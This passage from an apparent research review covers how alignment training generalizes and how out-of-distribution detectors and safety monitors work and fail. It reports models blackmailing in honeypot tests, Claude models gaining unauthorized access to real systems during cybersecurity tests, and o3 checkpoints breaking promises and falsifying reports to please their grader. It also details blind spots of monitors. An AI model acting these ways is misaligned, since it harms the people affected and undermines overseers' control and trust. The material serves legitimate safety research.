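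These were experimental versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that Anthropic did not release. A strength of the design is that Anthropic finished pretraining Sonnet 4 before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the pretraining data couldn't have included it.

### Why reasons might transfer further than examples

Suppose a training transcript shows a model that could sabotage a rival system but does its assigned work instead. Many rules would produce this behavior, such as "ignore suggestions in staff emails", "finish urgent tasks first" and "don't deceive people". These rules lead to the same action in the training scenario but to different actions elsewhere. Adding an explanation that appeals to honesty eliminates some of them, so it provides information about the intended rule that the action alone doesn't.

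The researchers favor an explanation of this kind, and one of their experiments supports it. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, barely less than with no extra training. Both versions of the data contained the same user dilemmas, so practice with dilemmas can't explain the improvement from the rewritten version.

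But the rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasons given for it. The comparison between the two sets of near copies is cleaner because both sets ended in a refusal, though the extra instructions may still have changed the model's openness and deference along with its reasoning. There is good evidence that the content of a response matters beyond the action it shows, but weaker evidence that the reasons are responsible. These reasons are the explanation written for the user, since the researchers had turned off the model's extended thinking, the longer reasoning it can do before it answers.

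Another possibility is that the model learns from the explanations which character to be. Pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction, where many AIs behave badly. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model acts the way its pretraining text suggests an AI would. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools, but in the honeypots the model acted through tools. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

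This resembles the earlier defaults for classifiers and for questions a model can't answer, but here the model falls back on a character instead of a constant output or "I don't know". If the hypothesis is right, training on a few pages of careful advice could affect behavior in new situations more than training on thousands of refusals, because the advice shows the character more clearly.

### Documents, stories and later training

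If the default comes from pretraining, developers can also try to change it there. Kutasov and colleagues took a base model, which has had only pretraining, and trained it on synthetic documents before teaching it to chat. Some documents were blog posts, papers or podcast transcripts that discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. When the model was trained on a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

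The training carried over to a test that differed from the training text in both format and subject. Still, 19% is a high rate of blackmail, so the result is better evidence that such transfer happens than that it is sufficient. The rate kept falling as the researchers added documents, up to 350 million tokens.

They also found that the model hadn't fully adopted the character. It answered differently when they asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think. The gap persisted after further training on good responses, and even Claude Opus 4.5, a released model, had it.

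Alignment learned early could wear off during reinforcement learning (RL). To test this, the team applied RL to four versions of a smaller model, three of which had first been trained on constitutional documents. The benefit of the documents persisted. However, the RL tasks all targeted harmlessness, so they reinforced the earlier training. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

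More varied training data also helped, though less than it had for the game-playing agents. The team added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat tasks with harmful requests. The tools were never useful for the tasks. Scores on the honeypots then improved somewhat faster during training, even though no task required the model to act on its own.

Other projects report transfer. A summary of *Model Spec Midtraining* by Anthropic reports that models generalize better from alignment training when they are first taught the content of their specification. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

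OpenAI reported that RL on realistic scenarios that call for traits such as truthfulness improved scores on a range of alignment tests. The gains may depend on the model, however. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the core results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

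### Evidence from released models

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on near copies of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were trained with the newer methods. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots.

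This matches the experiments but is weaker evidence of the cause. The company changed much else between these models, including its RL environments and rewards, and Opus 4.5 is in a larger model class than Sonnet 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

Incidents soon showed that models can score well on such tests and still fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside contractor's misconfigured test environment had let them reach the internet. In a fourth, at the UK AI Security Institute, evaluators had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorized actions.

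Anthropic blames the incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The honeypots were supposed to measure something very close to the second problem. By May 2026, the company had applied its newer methods to every production model since Opus 4.5. The incidents don't establish how often such failures happen, and the evaluators had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, but the failures were real and occurred outside the fictional scenarios.

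In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The team's view is more pessimistic than *Teaching Claude Why* might suggest, but the two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets and found a few that transferred well to particular tests, while several obvious ones, including thousands of correct refusals, transferred badly. Without such comparisons, a developer probably shouldn't expect to pick the right dataset.

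### Learning what the grader rewards

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Such a reward-seeking model does what it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, this model acts the same as one that shares its developers' aims.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They fine-tuned copies of a model on fabricated documents that set the grader against another authority. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. For the other copy, the researchers swapped the two preferences. If $f$ is a behavior and $R$ is how often the model shows it, the measure is

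$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $G_f$ means that the documents describe a grader that prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that they describe developers who prefer the opposite. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The conflict is necessary because a model that learns only about the grader's taste may assume that users share it, and then change its behavior to please the users.

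The researchers applied this to checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities but not safety. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader "rewards completion" | Broke promise when grader "rewards honesty" | Difference |
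|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern, as did harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the average tendency to side with the grader rose during training, whichever authority the grader was set against, though the rise was clear on some tests and mixed on others. When two other authorities conflicted, the balance between them changed comparatively little.

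To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method correctly identified the models that pleased the grader and OpenAI's leadership in all four tests, but it identified the model that pleased users in only one of the four on average. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which started from one that already favored the grader. This is plausible, but it also means we don't yet know how accurate the method is for models with weak or mixed preferences.

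The o3 results come from a real production run, so they are closer to practice than results from an artificial model would be. But the checkpoints had no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend also may not hold for every RL run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and found no such effect.

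More varied training taught agents the intended goal in games, but it may do little to prevent reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts its grader and acts on that prediction has zero regret in every environment, meaning there is no gap between its reward and the best possible reward. A search for high-regret situations would therefore find nothing to train on. Adding cases where the grader is wrong wouldn't help either, because training would still reward the model for matching the grader's judgment.

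More varied training could even make matters worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during RL. It predicts that, for the same compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A trick that works in one kind of task becomes less useful when that task is a small part of training, whereas attending to the grader helps in every task. But the same pressure should favor any broadly successful strategy, and sincerely doing the task well could be one. Which strategy spreads may depend on what the model learned before RL, which is a reason to take the work on constitutional documents seriously.

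### A model built to fail on a new label

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built language models whose RL training succeeds by every measure taken on the training tasks and ruins performance elsewhere. Their idea is that a model may behave like a mixture of several policies, and that training may change which policy it expresses without changing the policies themselves. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the mixture is

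$$\pi_w(y|x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\pi_i(y|x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

Each $\pi_i$ is a fixed policy and $w_i$ is its share of the mixture. RL adjusts the numbers $\eta_i$ to raise the average reward on the training tasks, $\sum_i w_i r_i$, where $r_i$ is the average reward of policy $i$ on those tasks. In small steps, each number changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\Big(r_i - \sum_j w_j r_j\Big)$$

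so policies that do better than the current average gain share and the others lose it. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy with less than the best training reward eventually shrinks to nothing. How a policy behaves on other tasks doesn't enter the equation at all.

Researchers tested this with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on easy multiple-choice science questions. Each prompt began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". One policy, "Alice", answered correctly after label A and refused after label B, and the other, "Bob", did the reverse. They fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of Alice's and Bob's responses, each starting with its policy's name. The model learned to answer as Alice about half the time and as Bob the rest.

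The researchers then ran RL on questions with label A only and rewarded correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 after label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 after label B. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model hadn't lost the ability to solve them. When they trained on label B instead, the model learned to answer as Bob and refused questions with label A.

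RL mainly removed Bob's refusals. It taught the model little about science, since the original Gemma model already scored 0.65. If Alice is right about 60% of the time and speaks half the time, the expected accuracy before RL is 30%, and RL should double it. In preliminary runs that sampled answers according to the model's probabilities, accuracy did rise from 0.30 to 0.60. The main experiment always took the most likely response, which exaggerated small imbalances between the two names and gave the starting accuracy of 0.40.

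The training results did not show the failure because training contained no prompts with label B. Reward rose steadily, and a test on held-out questions with label A would also have shown improvement. On prompts with label A, Alice gives the same answers as a policy that is competent under both labels, so only prompts with label B can distinguish the two.

The mixture also had no policy that answered under both labels, so RL couldn't have selected one. If it had included a third policy, "Carol", that did as well as Alice on A and as well as Bob on B, Alice and Carol would have earned the same training reward. A second result in the paper implies that whichever of them started with the larger share would increase its lead. In this idealized case, the behavior under label B depends on the mixture before RL, and more training on A doesn't correct it.

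The effect appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also appeared when the two sets contained different kinds of questions instead of artificial labels. When one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, the separation was slightly less complete, and the model still occasionally answered correctly in the untrained setting. The researchers changed these features one at a time and found it difficult to change them all at once.

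Another version used years as labels, to imitate a developer who keeps updating a model on recent tasks. The three policies answered questions labeled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. RL on questions labeled 2025 made the second policy dominant, and RL on questions labeled 2026 then made the third dominant. Accuracy on questions labeled 2027 stayed at zero throughout, because no policy in the mixture answered them.

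Barzdukas and colleagues call their constructions "deliberately simple and artificial" and present them as an existence proof. The experiments show that a model can succeed in training and still fail completely on the same task under another label, but they don't measure how often this happens in models that nobody designed to fail. The closest evidence from a production model comes from the cancer research test, where Claude Sonnet 4 behaved differently in the same scenario under a different name. Nobody had trained it to do so, but it misbehaved quite often under either name.

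## How detectors score unfamiliarity and what the scores miss

A model can do well in training and still fail completely under a label it has never seen, so designers may want a separate detector to flag such inputs. The detector needs a score that tends to be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. The score usually comes from the network that already does the task, because that network reduces each input to a short list of values that are easier to compare than raw pixels or words.

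### Scores from a classifier's outputs

A classifier turns an image into features, which are the values in its last hidden layer, and then into one raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest detector, from Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 baseline, uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the top class. An input counts as unfamiliar when this is low, so the score is

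$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs outputs a logit of 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The probability of "cat" is $e^4/(e^4 + 1)$, or 98%, and the unfamiliarity score is only 0.02. A photograph of an airplane that produces the same logits gets the same probability of "cat" and the same low score.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this score ignores how large the logits are overall. The energy score takes their size into account:

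$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Energy is high when all the logits are low, meaning that the network found little evidence for any class.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 98% | −4.02 |
| (14, 10) | 98% | −14.02 |
| (4, 4) | 50% | −4.69 |
| (0, 0) | 50% | −0.69 |

A picture of a cat next to a dog might produce the logits (4, 4). Its maximum softmax probability is as low as it can be with two classes, but its energy is slightly lower than that of (4, 0), so it looks more familiar by energy. Energy doesn't help with the airplane, because any score computed from the logits alone gives the airplane and the cat the same value if their logits are the same.

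### Distances, likelihoods and disagreement

Other detectors use the features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features $\phi(x)$ lie from the nearest class, relative to how much familiar features vary in that direction:

$$d^2(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average of the training features in class $c$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features spread around their class averages. Suppose a class is centered on (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first axis, 1 along the second, and no correlation. The squared distance is 16/4 = 4 for the point (4, 0) and 9/1 = 9 for the point (0, 3). The second point is more anomalous, although it is nearer the mean, because training features vary less along the second axis.

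A generative model, which learns to produce data like its training data, offers a more direct measure. It assigns each input a likelihood $p(x)$, and the score is $-\log p(x)$. Longer texts almost always have lower likelihoods, so for language models the usual score is perplexity, which averages over the $T$ tokens of the text:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

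If the model gives every token a probability of 1/5, the perplexity is 5, and if it gives every token 1/100, the perplexity is 100.

Designers can also train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. Let $H$ be the entropy of a prediction, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of the $M$ networks' predictions $p_m$. Then

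$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

If two networks both assign 50% to cat and 50% to dog, their predictions are uncertain but agree, so the disagreement is zero. If one assigns 100% to cat and the other 100% to dog, the average is still 50/50, but the disagreement is 0.69, the maximum for two classes.

### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers measure the wrong thing. A designer wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but logit scores measure whether the label is uncertain, and feature scores measure whether the features are far from those seen in training. Uncertain labels and distant features often coincide with a different distribution, which is why these detectors work as well as they do, but classifier training does not ensure this.

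In one demonstration, a small network learned to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When it was given pictures of dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, so training didn't require it to learn one. Another network, trained only on automobiles and trucks, classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks.

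Uncertainty can also be high on familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and classifiers are less certain about these photographs even though they come from the same source as the training images. Li and colleagues found that logit scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On close-ups of striped surfaces, which belong to no ImageNet class, the scores did about as well as chance.

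Across 14 image models and three sets of unfamiliar images, the maximum softmax score flagged an average of 33.5% of the unfamiliar images at a false positive rate of 5%. The energy, entropy and maximum logit scores each flagged less than 40% on average.

The scores look even worse in the paper's test on text, but that test is less convincing. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was given sentence pairs based on image captions. At a false positive rate of 5%, the logit scores flagged between 4% and 5% of these pairs, which is no better than guessing. However, the task was the same as in training, and the model may have been able to do it on captions too. On a second test set, made from questions and Wikipedia text, the scores flagged between 12% and 17% of the inputs.

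### The oracle test

A detector can fail because the network's features lack the information needed to recognize unfamiliar images, or because the detector uses those features badly. To tell these causes apart, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images: new object classes, textures, and photographs of plant and animal species. For each pairing of network and image set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector never gets examples of the unfamiliar images in advance. They then tested the oracle on images it hadn't seen.

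On the harder sets, even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate the two groups. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate the groups where a linear one can't, but the oracle is a reasonable estimate of how well the features distinguish the groups.

Mahalanobis distance did considerably worse than the oracle, largely because it also counted differences unrelated to unfamiliarity. The researchers showed this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They computed these directions from familiar and unfamiliar images together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best detection. Using only these directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two networks that were transformers,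 it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

However, the 32 directions that worked best for new object classes made the detector worse at flagging textures and species. The features contained the information needed, but designers would have to know which unfamiliar inputs to expect before they could choose which directions to use.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap in tests on documents, newsgroup posts and other data. In 19 settings, a classifier given labeled examples of the unfamiliar class reached an AUROC of between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data closed the gap. The gap varied widely. For office memos, the classifier reached 0.985 and Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937, a difference that many applications could tolerate. For posts about Macintosh hardware, the classifier reached 0.882, while detectors without labels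 reached between 0.51 and 0.60. So a score that measures something other than unfamiliarity may still be a good stand-in for it, but designers can't tell from familiar data alone whether it is.

### Outlier exposure

If a classifier has no reason to learn what sets unfamiliar inputs apart, designers can give it one. Outlier exposure adds a set of auxiliary images that belong to none of the classes and trains the network to be unconfident about them. The loss is

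$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\,\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\,\ell(f(x'), u)$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $D_{\text{in}}$ is the ordinary training set, $D_{\text{out}}$ is the set of outliers, $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. With two classes, an outlier that produces the logits (4, 0) has a loss of 2.02 in the second term, whereas equal logits have the minimum, 0.69. Robust versions also train on outliers that an adversary has altered.

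This method combines training with detection. The network learns to assign equal probabilities to all classes as a cautious default, just as a language model learns to say "I don't know" from relabeled questions. At run time, a detector still flags inputs for which the network's confidence falls below a threshold.

Li and colleagues trained one network normally on CIFAR10 and another with outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection of most kinds of new class, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. What the network learned about one kind of outlier therefore didn't carry over to every other kind. Likewise, after Hein and colleagues trained a network on noise images, it was still overconfident on photographs of new classes.

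Outlier exposure also reduced the network's accuracy on familiar images, and reduced it by more than 10% on shifted images of familiar classes, such as blurred photographs or photographs from other collections. Training the network to have low confidence on a wide range of images apparently lowered its confidence on some that it could otherwise have classified. This is a serious drawback for designers who want the network to handle covariate shift and abstain only on new classes. The experiment used one small network and one set of outliers, though, so the size of the loss may not be typical.

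### An "unseen" class, ensembles and scale

Another fix is to add an explicit class for everything else. Li and colleagues call this the most natural way to fix the mismatch, because the network is then trained on the question the designer wants answered. But it works only if the examples in the extra class resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "unseen" class. It then recognized bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. They also worry that in a field such as autonomous driving, each unfamiliar input may be unfamiliar in a new way.

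Ensembles measure uncertainty about which model is right, and that uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data it would vanish, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In one experiment, researchers fitted a range of possible final layers on top of a fixed network that classified images of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the range narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse.

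This argument is weaker than the others because it assumes that enough familiar data would determine a single model, which is plausible for one linear layer but not for a whole network. When training is underspecified, equally accurate networks can behave differently after deployment. An ensemble could detect those differences however much familiar data it was trained on, but it would still miss an airplane that all its members confidently classify as a cat.

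Detection improves with scale. In the paper's tests on new object classes, the maximum softmax score had a recall of 23% with ResNet-50, an older and fairly small network, and 44% with the largest version of DINOv2, a Meta model pretrained on a huge collection of internet images. But the oracle's error with DINOv2 was still above 5%, and the best real detector still performed much worse than the oracle.

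Broad pretraining improves detection partly by making fewer inputs unfamiliar. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that supplied the test's new classes, were much better at detecting those classes, even though their accuracy on familiar classes barely changed. This helps in practice because broad pretraining covers many of the objects a system will meet, but such a test overstates how well the network will detect objects absent from its pretraining.

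### Generative models

Generative models avoid the cat-and-dog problem because they learn what the training data look like, not just what separates the classes. Li and colleagues object that this still isn't what a detector needs. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input is OOD instead of in-distribution (ID):

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

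A model of familiar data supplies only $p(x \mid \text{ID})$, the probability of an input given that it is in-distribution. Suppose the training set is half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat, all equally common within their species. A model that captures breeds perfectly gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so by likelihood every dog looks far less familiar than every cat, which doesn't help detect unfamiliar inputs such as airplanes.

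The paper's simplest example shows that a worse model of the familiar data can be a better detector. Each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The true model of the familiar data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly places the familiar data far to the left flags the largest numbers, which gives an AUROC of 0.921.

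The absurd model outperforms the true one only because the unfamiliar numbers happen to lie on the right. If their mean were −2, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the true model would still have 0.855. The example suggests that the best detector depends on which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. It is weaker evidence that likelihood is a bad choice for a designer who doesn't know what those inputs will be.

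When researchers deliberately worsened a statistical model of ImageNet features, it got steadily better at detecting new object classes. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting species but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct textures from noisy copies despite never having trained on them, so its loss gave little sign that they were new.

Some detectors test whether an input is typical instead of whether it is likely. When $d$ is large, nearly all samples from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from the center, although the center is the most likely point. The center is therefore highly atypical in its distance but typical in the average of its coordinates. Someone has to choose which property to test, and the right choice again depends on the unfamiliar inputs.

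### When detection is learnable

Learning theory gives a more exact account of what a detector can achieve from familiar examples alone. Fang and colleagues consider two error rates, the error on familiar inputs, $R^{\text{in}}$, and the error on unfamiliar ones, $R^{\text{out}}$. With a share $\pi$ of unfamiliar inputs, the total error of a detector $h$ is $(1-\pi)R^{\text{in}}(h) + \pi R^{\text{out}}(h)$. For a given pair of distributions, detection is learnable if and only if, for every $\pi$,

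$$\inf_h \big[(1-\pi)R^{\text{in}}(h) + \pi R^{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-\pi)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \pi \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $\inf$ is the lowest value that any available detector can reach or approach. In other words, being as good as possible on familiar inputs must not conflict with being as good as possible on unfamiliar ones.

An extreme case shows why overlap breaks this condition. Suppose every input, familiar or not, is the same gray square. Accepting it gives no errors on familiar inputs, and flagging it gives none on unfamiliar ones, so the right side is zero. But no detector can both accept and flag the same square. Accepting it is better if 30% of inputs are unfamiliar, and flagging it is better if 70% are. The training data are identical in both cases, so no learner can use them to determine which is better.

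Detection can be impossible to learn even when the two groups don't overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that detectors made from ordinary fully connected networks can learn it in all non-overlapping cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a color image of 32 by 32 pixels has about $10^{7398}$ possible versions, so meeting it gives little reassurance. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different settings need different algorithms.

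The positive results rely on stronger assumptions about the data. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a cautious learner that accepts an input only if no unfamiliar distribution consistent with the training examples could have produced it. If a gap of at least $\tau$ separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, the learner accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training example and flags the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false positives become rarer as training examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without a gap if the density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs changes smoothly. Assuming that familiar inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes, is enough only if their distribution also has a density.

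These results help to show that a classifier can discard the differences a detector needs. Pictures of dogs don't overlap with pictures of cats as images, but their features overlapped in a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, because the network discarded what distinguishes them. No detector that uses only those features can fully separate the two.

### How well current detectors do

The best recent detectors are clearly better than the 2016 baseline, but the margin depends on which unfamiliar images they are tested on. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared 12 detectors on ImageNet classifiers with three architectures. Their own score had the best average. It measures how much an input's features would add to the diversity of each class's features, and gives more weight to classes the network assigns higher probability.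 The table gives AUROC, then recall at a 5% false positive rate.

| Unfamiliar images | Maximum softmax | Vendi Novelty Score |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (similar to ImageNet classes) | 0.709 / 19% | 0.752 / 24% |
| NINCO (similar to ImageNet classes) | 0.799 / 35% | 0.862 / 53% |
| Textures | 0.836 / 41% | 0.920 / 70% |
| OpenImage-O | 0.852 / 48% | 0.926 / 71% |
| iNaturalist | 0.888 / 59% | 0.967 / 87% |
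| Average | 0.817 / 40% | 0.885 / 61% |

An average recall of 61% is a large improvement, but if 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, only about one in nine flagged inputs would actually be unfamiliar.

The hardest current test uses ImageNet's labeling mistakes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled as an electric ray. These images went through the same selection as the familiar ones, whereas other tests take their unfamiliar images from a different collection, so a detector may respond to a difference in photographic style. At a false positive rate of 5%, no combination of model and detector flagged more than 49% of the 655 images, and the best result for a classifier trained on ImageNet was about 36%. The original annotators mistook these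 images for members of an ImageNet class, so the images are difficult for people too and probably harder than most unfamiliar images a system would meet.

Large pretrained models best address the complaint about missing features, since they learn from far more than one set of classes. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used features from DINOv3 without further training or class labels. They reached an AUROC of 0.943 with CIFAR100 as the familiar images and CIFAR10 as the unfamiliar ones. None of the 12 detectors that Pasarkar and Dieng applied to a small network trained on CIFAR100 exceeded 0.794 on the same pair. Barkley and colleagues also found that the choice of detector mattered less as the models grew. But the 36% recall on ImageNet's mislabeled images came from a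 DINOv3 model with 7 billion parameters, so good features haven't solved the hardest cases.

Detectors can also use models trained on images with captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP. Such a detector compares an image with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of other names, and flags the image if the other names fit better. The other names act as an "unseen" class described in words, so designers don't have to collect examples of it. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.967 on textures with a detector of this kind, but only 0.842 on NINCO. The approach also depends on what the model learned from its captions. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested three CLIP-based detectors on a specialized image dataset, and they generally did worse than detectors designed for the task.

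A detector that does well on a benchmark may do worse on a designer's own network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks that shared an architecture but were trained differently. No detector was best on every network, and several performed at or near their best on the standard network that researchers usually use to develop detectors. On average, detection improved as network accuracy rose to the level of that standard network, then declined slightly. Some methods that help a network generalize, such as training on blends of two images, compress its features and make familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. Designers who improve a model's own behavior on new inputs may therefore weaken its detector, and should retest the detector afterward.

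Mistakes in building a benchmark can also make a detector look far worse than it is. One of Balachandran's detectors had an AUROC of 0.326 on a document benchmark, well below chance. The network had trained on the "unfamiliar" class, office memos, and the detector's examples of familiar documents included memos. When Balachandran removed the memos and trained again, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A check of 24 standard pairs of datasets found no sign of this mistake, apart from one alarm on a pair known to be difficult.

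### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that designers should judge a safety monitor by how many wrong predictions it stops and how many correct ones it blocks, rather than by how well it recognizes inputs from a different distribution. A safety monitor exists to stop wrong predictions, and even perfect recognition of such inputs doesn't guarantee that a system is safe.

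A network trained on CIFAR10 correctly classified 93.7% of the original test images, 80.4% of images brightened by a factor of two, and 37.9% of those brightened by a factor of four. It is unclear how much brightening makes an image out-of-distribution. A detector that flagged every image brightened by a factor of two would block about four correct predictions for each wrong one.

The researchers also simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar one, in 54 combinations of network and dataset. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because networks also make mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were shifted or adversarially altered versions of familiar ones.

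The 7% probably understates the problem for many real systems, because it depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 inputs belong to new classes, and the network classifies 93.7% of the rest correctly. It then makes 1,000 errors on new classes and about 6,240 on familiar ones, so a perfect OOD detector would catch only 14% of the network's errors.

The best score also depends on the goal. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, the maximum softmax score separated correct predictions from wrong ones on familiar images with an AUROC of 0.848. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance. But GRAM was among the most reliable detectors of unfamiliar images, while maximum softmax ranked fairly low. Maximum softmax separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.907 when the network had classified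 the familiar images correctly, but only 0.677 when it had misclassified them. A system that needs to catch both ordinary errors and new classes may need two scores.

Guérin and colleagues also suggest fitting a monitor only to the training examples that the network gets right, whereas designers usually use all the training data. This change raised one monitor's recall for errors from 75% to 77%. Its precision fell slightly, a statistically significant change but too small to alter the rounded average of 68%.

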